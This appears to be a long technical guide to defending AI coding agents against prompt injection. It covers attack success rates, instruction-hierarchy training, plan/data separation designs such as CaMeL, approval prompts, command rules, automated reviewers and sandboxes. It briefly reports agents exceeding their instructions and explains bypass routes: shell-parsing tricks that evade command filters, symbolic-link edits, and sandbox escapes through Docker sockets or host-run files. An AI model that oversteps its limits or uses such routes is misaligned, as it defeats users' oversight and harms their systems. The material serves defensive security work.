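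The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports results for coding and computer use separately. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The coding result should therefore not be applied to a coding agent that also has a browser or can control the desktop.

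Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.41% on coding against adaptive attackers, with 200 attempts in each scenario. Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%. The older Opus 4.6 had a perfect coding score, so Opus 4.8's result more likely reflects a harder test than a weaker model. The Decoder reports two further tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, including the Gray Swan test described earlier.

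| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 1 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 78.6% | 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | 57.1% | 200 | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | Digital Applied |
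| Fable 5, Gray Swan's general test | 2.8% | 15 | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% | 15 | The Decoder |

In the other test, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement against indirect injection in Fable 5.1. Section 5.2 of the Fable 5.2 system card covers injection in agentic systems, according to an outline of the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

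According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The 97.13% figure is given without an attempt count, and the results for Opus 4.6 show how much that count can matter. The figure also predates GPT-6.2, which OpenAI covers in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

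#### An outside comparison

*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests models from several developers, including the current Gemini models, on the same attacks. It inserts attacks based on real incidents into long office tasks that use tools, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The tasks do not involve coding. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points, so the two Gemini models are too close to rank, but the gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real.

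PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which may mean it ran each case five times. A software pipeline generates the attacks from known examples, rather than having a person study one model's refusals and revise a failed attack, so the results are hard to compare with the adaptive tests in the system cards.

Opus 5 was tested in all three ways, and its failure rate was 0% as a browser agent, 2.0% in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% in *FrontierBreach*. Anthropic benefits from a low rate and PromptArmor from a high one, but the tests also use different tasks and attacks, so all three rates can be accurate without any of them being the model's general failure rate.

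Other models did far worse. Attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time across the 21 models in the original comparison, and 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5. A higher version number did not guarantee a better result. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3 and 50.0% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team should repeat its tests whenever the tool changes models, including when an automatic mode chooses the model.

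AIShellJack planted its text in rule files, which a model is supposed to follow, whereas a model can be trained to ignore instructions in a web page. The gap between AIShellJack's 84.1% and 0.41% therefore doesn't show that the problem has shrunk two-hundredfold. Yang and colleagues found high success rates for malicious skill files, which suggests that standing guidance was still a dangerous place for planted text well after Liu and colleagues ran their experiment. A team should report results for standing guidance separately from those for web pages, error reports and command output.

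### What a low rate means over many sessions

Even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be above zero. If each attack has probability *p* of working, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of about 2.3%.

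The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the tool will face. Running thirty instructions ten times each does not give 300 independent trials, because an instruction that fails once will probably fail again. If all 300 trials use the same weak wording, we can infer very little from the result about how often better wording would succeed.

A small success rate also adds up over repeated exposures. If each exposure independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% rate, that chance passes 50% after 69 exposures and reaches about 87% after 200.

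| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 50 exposures | 200 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

An exposure is a session in which the agent reads text that an attacker has poisoned. A developer who works only on private code may have none in a year. An agent that reads every new issue in a popular public repository could have many in a week, since an attacker can open as many issues as the site permits. The inventory helps estimate the number of exposures because it records who can write to each source.

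Real exposures are not fully independent. If attacks on Opus 4.6 had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given a more than 99% chance of at least one success by the 24th attempt, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack in a hard scenario achieved little. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from repeated attempts on the same target, though it can also understate it if the attacker improves by learning from each failure. When many developers' agents read the same poisoned package, one wording that works may succeed against most of them at once.

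A team that sees no successful injections in 300 trials cannot rule out a 1% success rate, which would mean an 87% chance of compromise over 200 exposures. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate under about 0.026%. To show that, a team would need about 11,700 trials with no successes, which is more than most teams will run. A smaller test is still useful for finding the sources an agent handles worst, comparing two products, or checking whether a defence lowers the rate by running the same cases with and without it.

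## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

A team can make injection attacks succeed less often by changing the model, the text the model sees, or the design of the agent around it. Training the model and marking or screening the text make a bad command less likely but can't rule it out, because the same model still reads the attacker's text and chooses the commands. Some agent designs keep the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the commands, but agents built this way usually finish fewer tasks.

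### Training the model to rank instructions

Model developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. OpenAI ranks tool output last, below the system, developer and user roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. The set starts with every possible response, and each role's instructions, applied in order of rank, rule out the responses that break them. If a role's instructions would rule out every remaining response, the model should ignore them.

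Taken literally, this rule alone could allow a planted request for one extra setup command, because the request may not conflict with anything the developer typed. The model also has to learn that a tool result has no authority to add work.

During training, a model can learn a shortcut, such as refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in valid JSON. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model in training break the rule, then revises the message based on the grade. The model in training earns a reward for following the rule. In some tasks a harmless request looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

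This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so these attacks still succeeded about one time in eight. The model's science and maths scores barely changed, but its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

The ranking also depends on how the harness labels text. Codex presents standing guidance as user instructions, so the model could give a poisoned rule file priority over a web page containing the same words.

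### Marking untrusted text

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways a harness can try to make the source of a text more obvious to the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after it.

Both are easy to add to an existing agent, but neither guarantees protection, because the model still has to respond to the marks as intended. Ye and colleagues' relabelling experiment and the agentjacking demonstration give reason to doubt that it will.

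### Screening text and actions

A classifier can check text before the agent reads it, or check a proposed action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does both.

An injection probe scans file contents, web pages and command output. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the agent still reads the planted instruction. Some other filters delete suspicious instructions. This is a problem in coding because they may also delete legitimate instructions, such as the installation steps in a README.

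A second classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so text planted in a file cannot reach it directly. If the text leads the agent to upload a secret key, the classifier sees an upload that the user never requested. But the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

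The review has two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also increased the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data, and from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. These tests measure whether the classifier recognises a dangerous action, not how often an injection gets past the whole system.

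Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder without this review, because developers can inspect them in version control. If an injection makes the agent add harmful code to a source file, the developer's own review may be the main protection.

To justify making auto mode the default, Anthropic cited a study in which the classifier caught 89% of planted dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned a separate evaluation, in which no injection succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios run ten times each. However, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an independent researcher succeeded in most of a small number of runs with an attack outside that test set.

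### Separating the plan from the data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to but not read, and ordinary software fills in the values when it makes a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection therefore cannot add a call to the plan.

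An injection can still corrupt the data in a call that the planner chose correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's email address in meeting notes and send a contract to it. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the contract to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a defence against this:

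1. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Values computed from it inherit this information.
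4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the plan includes reinstalling packages after a failed test, a false test result can trigger the reinstallation, but it cannot add a step the planner did not write.

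#### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested the CaMeL defence with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. A little of that drop came from giving the planner three attempts instead of the usual ten. *Twin Agent* puts the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%.

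The loss would probably be smaller with a stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found a modest loss for the strongest. CaMeL is also significantly slower than prompt-based or filtering defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the planner has to write long programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a program could send information.

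CaMeL's guarantee also fails if the software passes untrusted text to a planner as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database. The second, a coordinator, included a summary of them in its request to the third, which sent messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction planted in the database led it to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Coding agents that delegate work to subagents could have the same weakness.

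The fix sends the trusted request and the untrusted data through separate channels. In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the fix. Standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the flaw, although an attack designed to exploit it succeeded.

### Fixing a bug from a stranger's issue

Coding work is hard to plan completely in advance because the right change often depends on what the agent finds when it reads files and runs tests. Suppose a stranger opens an issue on the booking website's repository, reporting that bookings made near midnight appear on the wrong day, and ends it with an instruction to add an unrelated file.

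An ordinary agent reads the whole issue and may well add the file. Under strict separation, the agent that edits the code never sees the issue, so it has to guess what is wrong in a project that may have thousands of files.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let some information through, but only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. Their design would handle the booking bug as follows:

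1. A quarantined agent reads the issue and explores a copy of the repository. It returns a bug category from a list, an estimate of the fix's difficulty, and the file numbers and line numbers of suspicious code.
2. A planner that has not seen the issue examines this code in a clean copy and writes three possible repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge, which has seen the issue, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
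4. A privileged agent receives the chosen plan and the list of code locations, and fixes the bug in another clean copy.

The instruction to add a file cannot reach the agent, because none of the permitted fields can hold a sentence. The designers also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence. The stranger can still mislead the agent, for instance by getting the quarantined agent to point to the wrong code. Jacob and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from injection.

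Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, published in July 2026, allows short, ordinary text instead. An Explore Agent reads the issue and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which runs the commands. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, such as a suggestion to check the time-zone conversion. A detector blocks suspicious hints. Because the Explore Agent can see what information the Safe Agent already has, it sends only what is missing.

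Jacob and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 180 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, and Hu and colleagues tested it on 232, so the results are comparable only within each study.

| Test | Design | What reaches the agent that edits the code | Bugs fixed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | No defence | The whole issue | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Restricted data types | Categories, code locations and a plan | 45.0% | 0% |
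| Hu and colleagues | No defence | The whole issue | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Strict separation | Nothing from the issue | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Twin Agent | Short hints | 62.5% | 0% |

Restricting the data types prevented about 42 of the 180 fixes, while Twin Agent prevented none but roughly doubled the running cost. However, Twin Agent blocked every attack only in tests with fixed attacks. When Hu and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it, they took control of the Explore Agent every time and succeeded against the whole system in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. All 11 attacks failed when the researchers repeated them five times each, so success was partly a matter of chance. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and many shell commands fit within a hundred characters.

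Both designs treat the issue as the only untrusted text. The agent that edits the code reads the repository directly, so a poisoned README or package could still reach it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A team that cannot redesign its agent can still limit what it combines in one session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

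- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences even if an injection succeeds. For example, an agent that has no access to a key cannot leak it after reading a malicious issue.

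Ordinary coding work easily involves all three. The agent fixing the booking bug reads a stranger's text, may have access to the developer's keys and private code, and runs commands on a machine with an internet connection. The team could remove any one of these, but each choice has drawbacks:

| What the team removes | How the agent would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only issues and code from approved authors | It cannot handle strangers' reports, and packages and web pages need filtering too |
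| Sensitive access | It works on a disposable machine with public code and no keys | This suits open-source projects better than private ones |
| Outside effects | It edits a temporary copy with no network access, and a person reviews the result | It cannot install new packages or look anything up |

Meta gives the example of a coding agent that works across a company's internal systems. A filter screens everything the agent reads by author, and people review material that the filter wrongly excludes. This may be practical for a large company with its own code and tools, but a small team that relies on public packages would have much more to filter.

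Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. Starting a new session also works because the context is fresh, but only if the agent doesn't load a memory file that the earlier session could have poisoned.

### Can training solve the problem?

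Liu and colleagues argue that the flaw is architectural, because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream. They therefore expect filters to remain fragile, especially against attackers who disguise their instructions or spread them over several steps.

Newer models have lower attack success rates, but they differ from older models in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from training against injection. Guo and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they compared the same model before and after training. Still, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

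Two 2025 papers, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) and *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues), tested published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The attackers defeated most of the defences. Anthropic responds that layers still make an attack harder. In auto mode, an attacker has to avoid the probe or overcome its warning, persuade the agent, and then get the resulting action past a classifier that doesn't see the planted text.

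Combining defenses can stop attacks that get past a single layer. When Twin Agent was tested against attacks designed to defeat both of its layers, malicious hints passed the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of those 57. Together, the two layers stopped more than 95% of the attacks, although neither was reliable alone.

Liu and colleagues are right that training and filters have not produced a guarantee. Strict separation can guarantee only that an injection won't add tool calls, and it made the bug-fixing agent useless. Training also makes looser separation, such as Twin Agent's, more practical, because Twin Agent depends on strong models resisting short injections. Even so, if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who opened 15 malicious issues would have about an even chance of succeeding at least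 once. An agent that reads strangers' issues therefore also needs firm limits on what it can do after an injection succeeds.

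## Limiting which commands run and what they can reach

After the model proposes a command, four controls can stop it or limit the damage. The harness can ask the user for approval, apply rules about which commands may run, or have a second model review it. If the command runs, a sandbox limits the files, network and processes it can reach. The first three depend on a correct judgment before the command starts. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so its limits apply even if that judgment was wrong.

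### What an approval prompt has to show

An approval prompt is useful only if it describes what is about to happen. For a shell command, the user needs to see the whole command, including all its arguments, and the folder it will run in. For a file edit, the user needs to see the file's real location, because a project can contain a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but redirects to a file elsewhere on the computer. The harness should follow the link to find that location and clearly warn the user if it is outside the project.

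The harness also has to get the user's approval before it changes anything. An undo button afterwards is not enough, because another program may already have acted on the changed file.

Users should be able to tell how much they are agreeing to. Anthropic says Claude Code puts the word "unsandboxed" in the permission prompt's title when a command would run outside the sandbox. If a command needs a new network host, answering "Yes" allows that host for the current session, while "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in future sessions too.

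#### The GhostApproval dispute

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that a malicious project could make six coding tools change sensitive files outside the project, in some cases after a prompt that named only a harmless-looking project file. Wiz is a cloud security company owned by Google, which makes one of the six tools, Antigravity. Google fixed Antigravity, Amazon fixed Amazon Q Developer in language server version 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958), and Cursor fixed its editor in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549). Augment and Windsurf had not announced fixes when Wiz published.

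Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model. It argued that the user was responsible for the result because they had confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session began and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a project settings file can't meaningfully consent to a change to the file that controls remote logins.

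Wiz has the better argument about the edit prompt. Trusting a folder doesn't mean approving every change, which is why the harness requires approval for individual edits. If the prompt names the wrong file, even a careful user will be misled. Anthropic's argument is stronger as a warning about the trust dialog, since a user who trusts a malicious folder has already accepted risks that no edit prompt can remove.

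Anthropic later told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added a warning about symbolic links to Claude Code in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. However, Wiz's table of affected products lists the later version 2.1.42, and Wiz credits versions from 2.1.173 onwards with resolving links and warning users. The early warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company explains the difference in its statement. A team can check its own version by making a link in a test project to a harmless file outside it, then asking the agent to edit the file through the link.

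### How often people catch a dangerous command

Even an accurate permission prompt doesn't protect a user who approves it without reading it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some dialogs.

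Harmful requests are rare enough that people get used to saying yes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 of them would have needed the user's approval. An automated reviewer refused seven, so the user would have had to approve about a hundred routine requests for each one the reviewer refused.

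Anthropic's experiment, in which human testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, is better evidence of approval fatigue. The 1,053 paid testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through a session, each saw one planted command, which would not actually run. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

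The testers were not working on their own projects or computers, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that alone would not explain why they caught fewer commands later in the session. Some of the decline may have come from the testers who reached 50 prompts being the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Still, their catch rate was already poor for a security control early in the session.

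Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. A tool that prompts for every command may therefore get less supervision than one that prompts only when a command would leave the sandbox, contact a new host or do something the user cannot undo.

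### Rules about commands

A team can write rules that allow a command, refuse it, or send it to the user for approval. The harness enforces these rules, so they still work when an injection has misled the model. Anthropic explains that a sentence in CLAUDE.md forbidding a command influences what Claude tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. A deny rule in the settings blocks a matching command in every permission mode, including the mode that skips prompts.

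#### Why the text and the name are not enough

The simplest command filter searches a command's text for forbidden words, but the shell interprets that text before running the command. It fills in variables, replaces some expressions with the output of other commands and removes quotation marks, so the command that runs can differ from the text the filter checked. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI used this mismatch, which it calls GuardFall, to get past the command filters of every agent it surveyed except Continue.

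Rules that treat certain programs as safe by name are also too crude, because one program can do very different things. Git can display a project's history, but some of its options, and settings stored in the project, can make it write files or start other programs. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) recommends judging the exact invocation instead. The check should consider the arguments, the folder, the configuration that the program will load, and the possible side effects.

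Codex's rules do part of this. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the process:

1. Codex treats a command as a list of arguments, as the operating system would receive it, and compares the start of the list with each rule.
2. If the agent has joined several simple commands together, Codex checks them separately. A rule that allows adding files to a Git commit does not also allow a deletion that follows on the same line.
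3. If a script contains variables, wildcards, redirected output or other features that are hard to predict, Codex does not split it. It treats the whole script as a single shell command, so a narrow rule for one program inside it cannot approve the rest.
4. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, which helps a team notice mistakes before relying on the rule.

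Rules of this kind work better for permitting commands than for forbidding them. If the agent puts the arguments in an unexpected order, an allow rule may fail to match and give the user an unnecessary prompt, but a forbid rule may fail to stop the command.

#### What a rule cannot tell from the command

Even exact parsing does not show what a project's own commands do, and the agent may be able to edit the script that `npm test` runs. So it matters a great deal whether an approved command still runs inside the sandbox.

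In Codex, an allow rule lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox if the first attempt fails. Claude Code also has a separate list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if one of these commands runs a script in the project folder, Claude can write the script and then run it with the user's full access.

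Tests and other routine project commands should run inside the sandbox, where they need no exemption. Exemptions are for tools that can't work there, and each should cover as little as possible. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises against rules that name only a program, such as `python` or `curl`. It suggests longer prefixes such as `pnpm run lint`, but that command runs a script the project defines, so the longer prefix doesn't make it safe to exempt.

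### Automated review of actions

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both replace many approval prompts with a second model. They make different choices about what that model checks and reads:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, unless a narrow rule already allows them | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
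| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Both of these, plus tool output and the agent's visible updates |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews |

Codex's reviewer reads tool output, so it can check where a detail such as a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. But any text an attacker plants in that output also reaches the reviewer. Codex relies more on its sandbox, because the reviewer never examines an action the sandbox already permits.

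When auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Many users have allowed Python, and if that rule stayed active, the riskiest commands would bypass the classifier.

#### How much the reviewers catch

In Anthropic's experiment, testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier would have allowed, so neither stopped the other 110. At that rate, testers who reviewed only the commands the classifier let through would catch about one in twenty. They might pay more attention with so few prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

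Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as including a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Among the attacks that were new to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

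Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. OpenAI's researchers say many of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

In an independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This provides little evidence of how well the auto mode classifier works, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, when the latest Claude models ran without it. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may have come from the sandbox, which Auto-review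 keeps on and full access removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% rate may have changed since.

Miss rates in these tests range from under 1% to about 11%. An automated reviewer is a good replacement for hurried manual approval, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

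### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox restricts what a command can do, even if the command looked harmless beforehand. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that if Codex starts a package manager or a test runner, that program inherits the same limits. An installation script inside a package therefore has no more access than the command that started the installation.

A sandbox should deny access by default and allow only what the work needs, rather than allow everything except a list of known dangers. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a list will always be incomplete, because an operating system offers so many ways to start programs and reach services. Denying by default also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a build stops working when the team forgets to allow something it needs. Forgetting to block something causes no visible failure, so the team may not notice the gap before an attack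 uses it.

#### Files

Codex applies its sandbox by default, while in Claude Code the user or an administrator has to turn it on. Both sandboxes limit writing to the project folder and temporary folders unless the user adds others.

Read access needs more attention because Claude Code's default sandbox settings let commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting stops commands from reading the home folder and other places where users keep files. In Codex, a team can write a permission profile that limits reading to the project and the system files that development tools need. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a profile that also blocks `.env` files, where developers often store secrets. Permission profiles were still in beta when OpenAI described them.

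#### Network

Codex blocks network access for local commands by default. One setting turns it on, and a second, `network_proxy`, limits commands to an approved list of hosts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from connecting directly to the network. Their traffic goes through a proxy that checks each host against a list of approved hosts, which starts empty. In manual mode, the user decides whether to allow a host that isn't on the list. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. The mode that skips prompts also allows unlisted hosts, unless the user or an administrator has restricted commands to the approved list.

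Data can still be stolen through an approved host because Claude Code's proxy, by default, checks the host's name but does not inspect encrypted traffic. If a team allows all of github.com, for example, a command may be able to upload private code to a stranger's repository, and the proxy cannot distinguish that upload from an ordinary one.

#### Credentials

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a team has to name the files and environment variables (values that programs inherit when they start) that commands should not see. The team can deny a credential, which removes it entirely, or mask it, which gives the command a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when the command contacts a host that the team has chosen. On macOS, masking a file blocks it instead.

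Masking prevents a malicious script from copying a key, but the script may still be able to use it. For example, a script that can contact the package registry might use a masked publishing key to publish a package. Teams should therefore give keys narrow permissions as well as masking them.

Codex can start commands with no inherited environment variables, or with a short list of approved ones. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also describes an automatic filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The filter would miss a database password stored under another name.

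File and network limits depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read. If a command can write anywhere, it can change a startup file or program that is later run outside the sandbox.

### Gaps around the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Blocking a secret file in the sandbox settings therefore doesn't prevent Claude's Read tool from opening it. To prevent that, the team needs a matching permission rule or a boundary around the whole program.

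Two fallbacks can also let commands run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to the current permission mode. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. An administrator can enforce both settings for everyone, but commands on the exempt list will still run outside the sandbox.

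Teams should separately check which background services a sandboxed command can reach. Docker, which many developers use to run databases and other programs, has broad privileges on the computer and accepts requests through a local connection called a socket. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host system. A team should block such connections unless the work requires them. If it does, the team should consider moving the agent to a separate machine.

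#### Files that another program runs later

Cohen and colleagues work at Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors how agents affect developers' computers. They divide a sandbox's boundary into three parts: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. Most sandboxes focus on the first two. But a code editor, version-control tool or language extension outside the sandbox may run something from the project folder with the developer's full access.

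Their design rule is that anything the agent can write and a host program later runs lies inside the security boundary. A team that applies this rule asks which programs read the project folder and whether any execute what they find there, for example through hooks or task files.

Vendors handle some of these cases by making certain paths read-only. Codex protects a project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, shell startup files, Git's configuration and the settings folders of common editors. A list of paths can cover only programs the vendor has thought of, so Pillar also recommends running helper programs under the same limits as the agent and asking for approval when the agent creates something the host will run automatically.

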